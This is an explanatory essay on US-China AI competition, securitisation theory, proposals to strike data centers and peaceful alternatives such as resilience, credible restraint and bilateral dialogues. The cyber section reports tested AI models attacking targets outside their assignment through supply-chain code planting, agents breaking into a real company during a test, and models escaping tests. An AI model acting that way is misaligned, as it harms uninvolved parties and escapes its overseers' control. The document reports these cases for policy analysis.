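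Paul Scharre, a former soldier who works at CNAS, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that AI competition did not meet the definition of an arms race that the political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states at the same time, caused by their military rivalry and not by domestic pressures. By an estimate Scharre cited, AI took up less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and most of the money for AI came from companies looking for customers. But he thought each military's fear of falling behind could lead it to use AI systems before testing them properly.

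The label fits some of the competition better now:

| Part of Wallace's definition | In 2021 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormally fast growth in military spending | The Pentagon asked for about $0.8 billion for AI. | It asked for about $13 billion for AI and autonomous systems, mostly drones. |
| In two or more states at once | China published no comparable figure. | It still doesn't, but its armed forces are clearly buying AI. |
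| Caused by military rivalry | Companies were mainly chasing customers. | They still are, but the drone programs are largely a response to China and to the war in Ukraine. |

The two American budget figures count different things, so comparing them exaggerates the growth. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a more consistent series, in which the Pentagon's request for AI still more than doubled in three years, from about $0.8 billion for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. Even the $13 billion is about a fiftieth of what four American companies planned to spend on data centers and equipment in 2026.

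Competition in military drones looks increasingly like an arms race in Wallace's sense, and the same may be true of hacking tools. Building ever larger commercial models does not look like an arms race, because companies would be doing much of it even if China and the United States were allies. Participants in the 2025 forum organized by the Federation of American Scientists also warned against describing AI competition as a simple or symmetric race.

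Whether AI competition is a military threat matters less to the case for a strike than people on either side tend to assume. The United States and the Soviet Union were undoubtedly in an arms race for four decades, and each knew the other had built weapons to destroy it, yet neither bombed the other's factories.

### Cyberattacks and the evidence of harm

AI today comes closest to being a military threat through cyberattacks. In 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could find previously undetected software flaws. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats this as a sign of how high the stakes have become. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety rules.

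The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29 percent of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by planting malicious code in software that others would install. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test.

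These results all concern American systems and show that AI can be dangerous without anyone intending harm. TechRadar's writer cites the American models that have escaped from tests when he asks whether the United States is the right country to trust with AGI.

Remler thinks Washington pays too much attention to American models and too little to Chinese ones. He says Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks, and that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He wants the government to judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far behind they are. He is right, because a Chinese system that locks a hospital's records does the same harm even if an American system could have locked them faster.

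But this way of measuring danger weakens the case for a strike. If the harm comes from a fixed level of ability, who gets there first matters little, and every country or criminal group that reaches that level becomes a problem. Many already have capable models. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 further models from them, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Smaller models of this kind run on a laptop, and bombing Alibaba's data centers would not delete the copies people have downloaded.

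Chinese hackers do not need Chinese models to carry out attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations around the world. Claude ran on computers owned by Anthropic, an American company, or its suppliers, and Anthropic ended the operation by closing the group's accounts.

### From a security concern to a reason to attack

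Remler calls Chinese AI a serious and growing threat to American national security, but none of his six recommendations involves force. A person can accept his view of the danger and still think a strike absurd. Remler wants the government to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release, issue cybersecurity alerts, and set standards for cloud companies that host the models. He also recommends a classified testing program, monthly meetings with allies, and a twice-yearly report on China's AI industry.

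A hypothetical case shows how much more an attacker would have to know. Suppose American intelligence learns that a new Chinese model can find unknown flaws in power-grid software. This is a capability, and the sensible response is to find and repair the flaws first, perhaps with an American model. Then suppose a Chinese military unit starts using the model to map the grid in Texas. This is a military application and much more serious, but armies routinely plan against each other, and the United States could expel the intruders from its networks and warn Beijing.

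Now suppose that Chinese leaders have ordered the unit to shut down the Texas grid next week, and that one data center will run the attack. The evidence in this case shows capability, military use and intent, and it concerns a particular building. Whether to destroy that building would at least be a question of defense, though destroying it might still be a mistake if engineers could disconnect the grid's controls from the internet in time, or if the unit could run the same model somewhere else.

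The public evidence for the first stage is strong. The evidence for the second is fairly good, since both countries' armed forces are adopting AI and hackers working for states already use it. There is no public evidence of anything like the third. Stokes's preventive strike would come before the first stage, when the dangerous model did not yet exist. To justify it, officials would have to predict that China will build the model, that its leaders will decide to use it against the United States, and that repairs, warnings and an American copy will all come too late.

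## How politicisation and militarisation of AI are debated

Securitisation is the term scholars of international relations use for the process that sometimes leads governments to take extreme measures against one danger while tolerating others that kill far more people. For example, traffic accidents kill more people each year than terrorism, but as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, societies accept the accidents, while governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and wars. Securitisation theory helps explain what people mean when they accuse each other of politicising or militarising AI.

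### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which places issues on a scale. An issue is non-politicised if the state does not deal with it and nobody debates it in public. It becomes politicised when it enters public policy and the government has to make decisions and spend money on it. It becomes securitised when people treat it as a threat to survival that justifies emergency measures outside the normal political rules. Issues can also move back down the scale. Wæver called this desecuritisation and generally preferred it.

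To securitise an issue, someone with enough authority must claim that it threatens the existence of something valuable, such as a state, and that ordinary measures are not enough. An audience must then accept the claim. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has only made a "securitising move".

E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of the British prime minister David Cameron, who asked the House of Commons in December 2015 to approve air strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria. He said that Britain faced "a fundamental threat to our security", that it should not wait any longer, and that the only question was how best to fight terrorism. The Commons approved the strikes by 397 votes to 223. In 2013 it had narrowly rejected his motion on military action against the Syrian government.

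Securitisation theorists accept that threats can be real. The Islamic State group, for example, organized attacks in Europe. The theory can therefore help explain how Washington came to fear Chinese AI without showing whether the fear is reasonable.

Scholars also disagree about how drastic a response must be to count as securitisation. Buzan and his co-authors required emergency action that breaks free of the usual rules. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, argues that the relevant officials need only change what they do and justify the change by the threat. Suppose a Pentagon team quietly started choosing targets among Chinese data centers and cited AGI as the reason. That would be securitisation by Floyd's test but not by the stricter one, because armed forces plan for many wars that never happen and the team would be breaking no rules.

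### The strike proposal as a securitising move

Stokes's proposal includes an extraordinary measure but lacks most of the other elements. E-IR classifies think tanks as "functional actors", which can shape a debate but cannot lift an issue out of ordinary politics. Stokes left the White House years ago, and only officials could act on his advice. He says little about survival and worries mainly about American power relative to China's. His proposal is also less urgent than Cameron's, who told Parliament not to wait, because it asks officials to rehearse for a Chinese breakthrough that may never happen.

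Writers who describe AI competition as a matter of survival have mostly asked for something other than military strikes. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar program of building data centers and power supplies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommends a Manhattan Project for AGI, and also describes Chinese-made batteries in the American power grid as a possible threat to critical infrastructure. Few people would conclude that the Pentagon should plan to bomb battery factories. A government that calls a technology a security threat can still choose among many responses, most of them peaceful.

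Officials would decide whether to hold the exercise, and the president would decide whether to strike. The public might learn about the exercise or a strike only afterwards, because such planning is usually secret. There is no public evidence that any of them has accepted the idea. When the report came out, the two governments were setting up a channel for talks on AI. According to CNAS, their leaders had ordered it after meeting in Beijing in May 2026. The Global Times complains that most mainstream American media ignored the report, and says their silence feeds "war fever". Those outlets might also have ignored it because they did not think anyone in power would act on it.

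Even a proposal that nobody accepts can make an idea more familiar. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) had already described a pre-emptive strike on a rival's data centers as an extreme result of treating AI as a matter of national security. They warn that this treatment, called securitisation, can widen the range of policies the public considers acceptable. The Chinese complaint that merely discussing strikes poisons the atmosphere rests on a similar idea. If that idea is right, the headline writers who dropped the word "consider" may have done more harm than Stokes, even though some of them were mocking him.

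### What Chinese officials and media mean by politicisation

观察者网 wrote in its article on the report that technology competition "is not a reason to declare war". It accused American politicians and think-tank staff of a dangerous attempt to politicise and militarise technology. It was complaining that Americans were bending a technical matter to political ends. Securitisation scholars would call this securitisation, and the remedy would be to return AI to ordinary politics. Politicisation in their sense is harmless and often desirable, because it means that governments debate an issue and make decisions about it. China itself politicised AI in this way when its State Council published a national AI plan in 2017.

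China's foreign ministry often makes the same complaint. In February 2025, after Australia banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot from government devices, the ministry said it opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI and asked all countries, especially the major ones, to be prudent about military uses. In a 2021 position paper, it asked states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

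Chinese academics make related arguments. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by Tsinghua University, criticizes Washington's policy of "small yards with high fences", which means strictly guarding a few important technologies. She says this policy and exclusive technology alliances have not made the world safer.

The state-controlled newspaper Global Times used much harsher language in a commentary of 4 September 2026, which was an opinion piece and not a foreign ministry statement. The commentary says that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure is "indistinguishable from terrorism", and that American efforts to contain Chinese technology have slipped from a contest over rules into "fantasies of force". It also notes that Kurt Campbell, who helped found CNAS in 2007, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and suggests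 that Stokes's ideas could enter government in the same way.

The point about Campbell is fair, since people in Washington do move between think tanks and government. But the newspaper misrepresents Stokes. He advised policymakers to work backwards from the science of AGI, and the newspaper calls this a "frank admission" that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. Its comparison with terrorism also ignores the difference between discussing a strike and carrying one out.

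### How China makes AI a security matter

Jinghan Zeng, a scholar of Chinese politics, argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the Chinese government has itself framed AI as a security issue to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The message appealed to old anxieties about technological backwardness and to the Communist Party's concern for its own survival. Zeng warns that it could push China toward an inward-looking nationalism that damages the AI industry the framing was meant to help.

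In a later article, *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng writes that the American chatbot worried China because it was seen as a sign that China was falling behind, and because it might spread ideas that threatened the party's control. Beijing responded by regulating generative AI and developing its own. DeepSeek's success then caused similar anxiety in the United States.

The two governments can also mean different things by the same words. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) analyzed official texts on AI published by the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. The study recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other and scored each pair. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together.

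In the Chinese texts, *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, was most closely linked to "stability", with a score of 0.24. If each term appeared in a tenth of the passages, that score would mean they appeared together about two and a half times as often as chance predicts. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely linked to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). An American official who proposes cooperation on AI safety may therefore be thinking of systems that work properly, while a Chinese official may also be thinking of social order. Some of the difference probably arises because *anquan* covers both English words. The American texts include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

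Chinese military writers more openly frame AI as a matter of survival. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022. Ninety mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined, usually as a model to learn from or a standard to catch up with. In 2016 Hu Xiaofeng, the war-gaming expert who later co-wrote the PLA Daily article on AGI, argued that China could catch up in older military technology, but that a country that fell behind in intelligent weapons might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

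Like Cameron's speech, this describes a point after which it will be too late to act. Not all Chinese authors agreed. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". But few of the articles express such doubts, perhaps because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it.

The articles are not official policy, but China's leaders want military AI too. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, notes that Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese military's word for building AI into its forces. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, from Fudan University in Shanghai, recommends that China strengthen its ability to use AI in war and promote a global code of conduct.

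A state can sincerely want limits on a weapon and still build it until others accept the limits, so China's position is not necessarily hypocritical. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms control treaties while they were building missiles. But China's complaints about militarisation are not evidence that its own program is peaceful. Whether technology competition justifies war does not depend on what China is building.

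### What American officials mean by winning

American officials often describe AI competition in the language of conflict. The Trump administration began its July 2025 AI Action Plan by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Vice President JD Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" weaponizing AI at a Paris summit in February 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

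Some of these officials, though, mainly mean selling when they talk about winning. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that victory meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had effectively been proven wrong. Officials who think this way have little interest in Stokes's scenario, because they don't expect the breakthrough that a strike is supposed to prevent, and a war with China would disrupt the markets they want to win.

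According to Transformer, a news site about AI, some important members of the Biden administration worried that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and give the first country to build it lasting dominance. These officials accepted much of the argument for a strike, but they tried to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips, a trade policy that could fail without starting a war.

The language also varies between parts of the government. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 texts by American government bodies, scientific organizations and media. They distinguished threat language, which identifies an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action, from risk language, which describes more diffuse dangers that ordinary regulation can manage. They labeled passages by topic and counted the labels:

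| Share of all labels in the document | Biden's 2023 executive order | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 1.6% | 10.7% |
| Regulation | 20.3% | 3.3% |

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it and the president, referred to China 696 times. A national security body will naturally write more about armies than other institutions do, so the difference is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found more threat language in documents from Trump's first term than in those from Biden's, but had too few texts to tell whether the president or the type of institution made the difference.

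### Who promoted the race story

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China published its national plan, according to Transformer's 2026 investigation. Many of the people who spread the story also wanted something from the government:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organization needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.
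- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.
- In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.
- In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models said that it would "let China take the lead on AI."
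- In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, in support of requests that ranged from faster data center construction to looser copyright rules.

Companies that spread the story also benefited from government contracts. Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI signed a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. In January 2025 Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." Two months later he, Schmidt and a third author published the MAIM proposal. The advertisement and the proposal are compatible, because a country can try to stay ahead without making the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter. But a rival might take the advertisement as a call for such a bid.

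People also use the story of an AI race to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. If the same story can be used to justify both selling and withholding chips, it is little help to a government choosing between them.

The claim that China is racing toward AGI may be true even if some of its proponents benefit from it. Whether it is true depends on evidence about China, and some people who warn about a race have nothing to sell. Transformer's investigation also deserves some skepticism. It draws on a paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has long criticized race talk. Transformer's main funder also financed two of the research organizations that, according to the investigation, helped shape Biden's approach. Transformer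 discloses this connection, which gave it a reason to play down the organizations' role, but it did not do so.

Claims about what Beijing thinks can also go beyond the evidence. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, covered a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded. One speaker said China viewed AI as "an existential race". The report had found that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024 and was recruiting many more AI scientists in the United States. But a country might invest that much simply because it expects AI to be profitable.

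### Whether race talk is dangerous even without a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It makes cooperation look naive and safety checks look like delays, and it may start a race by convincing each government that the other is already racing. These harms are separate from the dangers of an actual race, in which developers might neglect safety to finish first.

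The best-known historical parallel is the "missile gap". John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, so the gap was in America's favor. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians disagree about how much the false alarm contributed, because the air force wanted a large missile force anyway.

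Something similar may have happened with AI. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use new technology to keep its lead over China and Russia. The White House published two AI plans in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's breakthrough. Chinese strategists took all this as a sign that they were falling behind, and Beijing's 2017 plan closely resembled the American ones. Americans then saw that plan as the start of a race.

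Each side could honestly say that it was responding to the other. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* concludes that such narratives have led both countries to invest more in military AI, and could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The order of events fits this conclusion, but China also had strong economic reasons to develop AI, and might have published a similar plan if Washington had said nothing.

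There is a little direct evidence that talk of an AI race hurts efforts to make AI safer. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. That is only one person's remark, but it is plausible that American rhetoric could weaken the people in China whom Washington most needs. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US-China competition has delayed an international safety framework. It is hard to tell how much of that delay comes from rhetoric and how much from real conflicts such as the one over chips.

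Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of such messages in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, published in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China, a warning that an arms race could lead to war, an appeal to common humanity, or no additional argument. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race.

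People who read the warning about war favored cooperation over investment. The other groups, including those who read the nationalist argument, supported both about equally. So a single nationalist message does not seem to turn the public against cooperation, and a warning like Hartung's may be more persuasive. But the survey took place years before most people had used a chatbot, and it cannot show how hearing such messages for a decade affects the officials who would plan a strike.

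### When the thing to protect is humanity

People who warn about the dangers of AI also use the language of survival. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many researchers and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this macrosecuritisation, because the speakers want to protect all of humanity. They cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that past attempts at macrosecuritisation mostly failed because rival great powers put their own security first.

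National and global security can still support each other. If the US government makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models also become harder for terrorists to steal. But people who speak for humanity can be more willing to use force than people who speak for a nation. Yudkowsky rejected any framing of AI as a contest between nations and still accepted airstrikes, whereas Remler sees Chinese AI as a threat to the United States and recommends reports, tests and alerts. In a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists also warned of risks to humanity, but they called for research and international governance.

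| What the speaker wants to protect | Peaceful measures | Force |
|---|---|---|
| One country | Remler's risk assessments and alerts | The strikes Stokes wants officials to consider |
| Humanity | The scientists' proposals for international governance | Yudkowsky's airstrikes against rogue data centers |

Governments can justify force more easily when they claim to speak for humanity, because almost any harm seems small compared with extinction. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the consequences of securitisation depend less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it describes the danger and responds to it.

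Governments could adopt many rules for AI without calling it a threat to survival. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, and makers of drugs and aircraft already face similar duties. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI model above a certain level of capability would probably need securitisation first. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may reply that ordinary politics is too slow. But emergency measures often outlast the emergency. The United States opened its prison at Guantanamo Bay for terrorism suspects in January 2002 and still held some of them there more than twenty years later. Yudkowsky's ban might have to last for decades, with the countries enforcing it claiming the right to strike data centers throughout.

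## Ways to reduce the danger without strikes

A government that fears a rival's AI but rules out bombing can make its own country harder to hurt, try to convince the rival that it means no harm, or seek limits that both sides would keep. Limits could reduce the danger the most, but they raise the question of force again, because somebody has to deal with a country that breaks them.

### Resilience instead of threats

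Mazarr, who co-wrote RAND's early criticism of MAIM, calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and cooperate on dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and gets better at tracing AI-enabled attacks to their source.
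3. It keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
4. It protects its data centers, power grids and other infrastructure so well that nobody could gain much by attacking them.

The last part matters most to him. He thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, because peace then rested on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, while MAIM has each side constantly threatening to attack first. He also doubts that the threat is believable, because each country has hundreds of AI-related targets and he thinks neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons.

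His proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and unevenly, so that a system might be brilliant at programming years before it transforms biology. Discoveries would still need testing, and new machines would still need factories. If he is right, a lagging country would never reach a point where it had to attack or lose everything. It would face a series of separate dangers, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on the water supply, most of which would not come from the rival government. It could reduce these dangers with better defenses, but not by bombing a Chinese data center.

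The proposal would help much less if AI progress suddenly accelerated. Mazarr concedes that leaders who expect a sudden jump might attack even if he is right about the technology. He thinks neither Washington nor Beijing expects one so far. He also admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

The second and fourth parts of his proposal also conflict. He wants the United States to know in detail about Chinese projects while hiding and dispersing its own. If China took the same advice, both countries would get better at hiding their projects, and each would have to guess more about the other's.

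In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also give priority to making the AI ecosystem resilient, so that a crisis would not disrupt American progress. They would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve, to deter a rival from using them to attack or escalate. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes and to keep as many options open as possible, not to win the race or slow it down.

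They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and the name suggests one in particular. In the 1950s, American bombers sat at a few bases where a surprise attack could have destroyed many of them. That gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike first in a crisis, and the United States a reason to launch early. Missiles in submarines and hardened silos reduced both incentives, because a government could absorb an attack and still retaliate.

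Data centers are harder to protect than missiles. A missile submarine only has to survive long enough to fire, but a data center needs power and cooling for months to finish a training run. Spreading the chips over more sites helps if the attacker is short of weapons. An attacker able to hit ten sites could destroy an entire program housed at ten, but only a tenth of one spread evenly over a hundred. Spreading the chips out would require more construction and slow the connections between them.

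Both strategies also leave the rival's project running. That is acceptable to someone who mainly fears a war or a sudden loss of power. For Yudkowsky, well-protected data centers would make things worse, because they would be harder to shut down.

### Promises a rival could believe

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if it were about to gain a huge lead in AI and wanted to keep other countries from attacking it first. They use "restraint" to mean deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI would make that easy, and getting those countries to believe it. Restraint in this sense doesn't mean building less AI.

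A government can reassure its rivals better by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise than by making an expensive gesture. A peaceful government might make such a gesture, but so would one that planned to dominate its rivals, since it has even more to gain from keeping them calm until it is ready. The simplest penalty is damage to the government's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they thought the United States had benefited. A country that dominated the world could also ignore foreign opinion.

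Several of the measures they examine need no new technology:

- AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint.
- The Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about its most secret AI-derived weapons.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike.

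Measures like the consultation rule can easily fail to cover the attacks they are meant for. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might involve no service members and be over in an afternoon. Some measures could also backfire. For example, a new rule about AI-designed weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons are coming.

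A more radical idea is to place many American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But losing $500 billion worth of chips would not deter a president who thought that dominating other countries was worth $5 trillion more than leaving them alone. He might also try to take the chips back by force, although he would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

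The United States could also try to build only models that would refuse to help with conquest. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would need to verify that the known models behave as promised. Those checks could reveal how American models work. The rival would also need to confirm that no secret models exist, which could mean searching the country for hidden data centers.

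Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. A rival may need reassurance only until it catches up. If the leader is about seven months ahead, as Epoch AI's average suggests, a promise that holds for a year or two might be enough.

Their proposal is harder to apply to Stokes's scenario, where China has the lead and would have to reassure Washington. Many of the measures work because Congress, voters or journalists can punish a president politically for breaking his word. The Chinese leadership faces weaker checks at home, so it has fewer ways to make its promises credible, though holding chips abroad could work for either country.

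### When cooperation pays

Both countries could agree to slow down instead of trusting the leader to behave well. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), works out when neither country would gain by breaking the agreement. In its basic model, two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI carefully or to accelerate by neglecting safety, and exactly one of them gets AGI first.

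The first country to get AGI receives A, and the other receives B, which is usually smaller. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful one has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. The last two columns of the table use invented numbers, with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

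| One country | Its rival | The first country's expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Careful | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Careful | Accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 6 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it occurs whenever

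(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side, which is 2 in this example, is what a country gains from a better chance of being first. When c is 3, the danger outweighs that gain, and each country does best by copying its rival. It is then stable for both to be careful or for both to race, so each government still has to be confident that the other will be careful. Cooperation becomes harder if leaders are convinced that AGI will bring dominance, which raises A. It becomes easier if they are convinced that a careless race is dangerous, which raises c.

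Governments can also change course over time. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Each country can stay careful until the other accelerates, and then accelerate permanently. Suppose c is still 1 and ordinary AI products earn the same at either pace. Their formula then implies that accelerating first benefits a country only if AGI has more than a 50% chance of arriving in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive then, the country ends up in a race that leaves it worse off.

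A round in this model is effectively the time it takes to catch a cheater. If AGI had a 5 percent chance of arriving each month, it would have about a 26 percent chance of arriving within six months. Inspectors who could catch cheating that quickly would deter both countries from trying it. If inspectors needed eighteen months, the chance of AGI arriving in that time would be about 60 percent, and a country would gain by cheating.

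The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that both governments agree about how dangerous the race is, and that the danger is the same whether one or both accelerate. If c were 1 when one country accelerated but 4 when both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 2 by racing and 3 by staying careful. Each would then try to scare the other into giving way, as in a game of chicken. The model also leaves out sabotage, which the players in Root's model can and do use.

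### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed on ways to communicate about AI, but not on any limits to it. Trump and Xi ordered a channel for discussing AI after their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Just before the two leaders met again in September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called these exchanges candid and constructive.

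At their September summit in Washington, the leaders of the US and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

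The "super intelligence" in the dialogue's name refers to AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump uses it because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The name is therefore not evidence that the two governments share Yudkowsky's fears.

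On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

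Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's account and a much vaguer one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

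Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal guardrails. When the interviewer asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement that included a commitment to strategic stability.

The two governments were still arguing over American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that their trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027 and that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

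The incident channel could help if an AI system caused trouble that nobody had ordered. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick warning from Washington could keep it from retaliating. But the channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

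Human control over military decisions would make it harder for a false alarm to turn into a war. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version is much broader. But neither government can easily check whether an officer is making a decision or merely approving a machine's output.

These talks address accidents better than deliberate attacks. If a president believed China was about to gain permanent dominance, little that he learned through an incident channel could change his mind. The dialogue on testing might eventually help more, because officials who compare test results have some evidence of what the other side's models can do.

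### Enforcing a treaty

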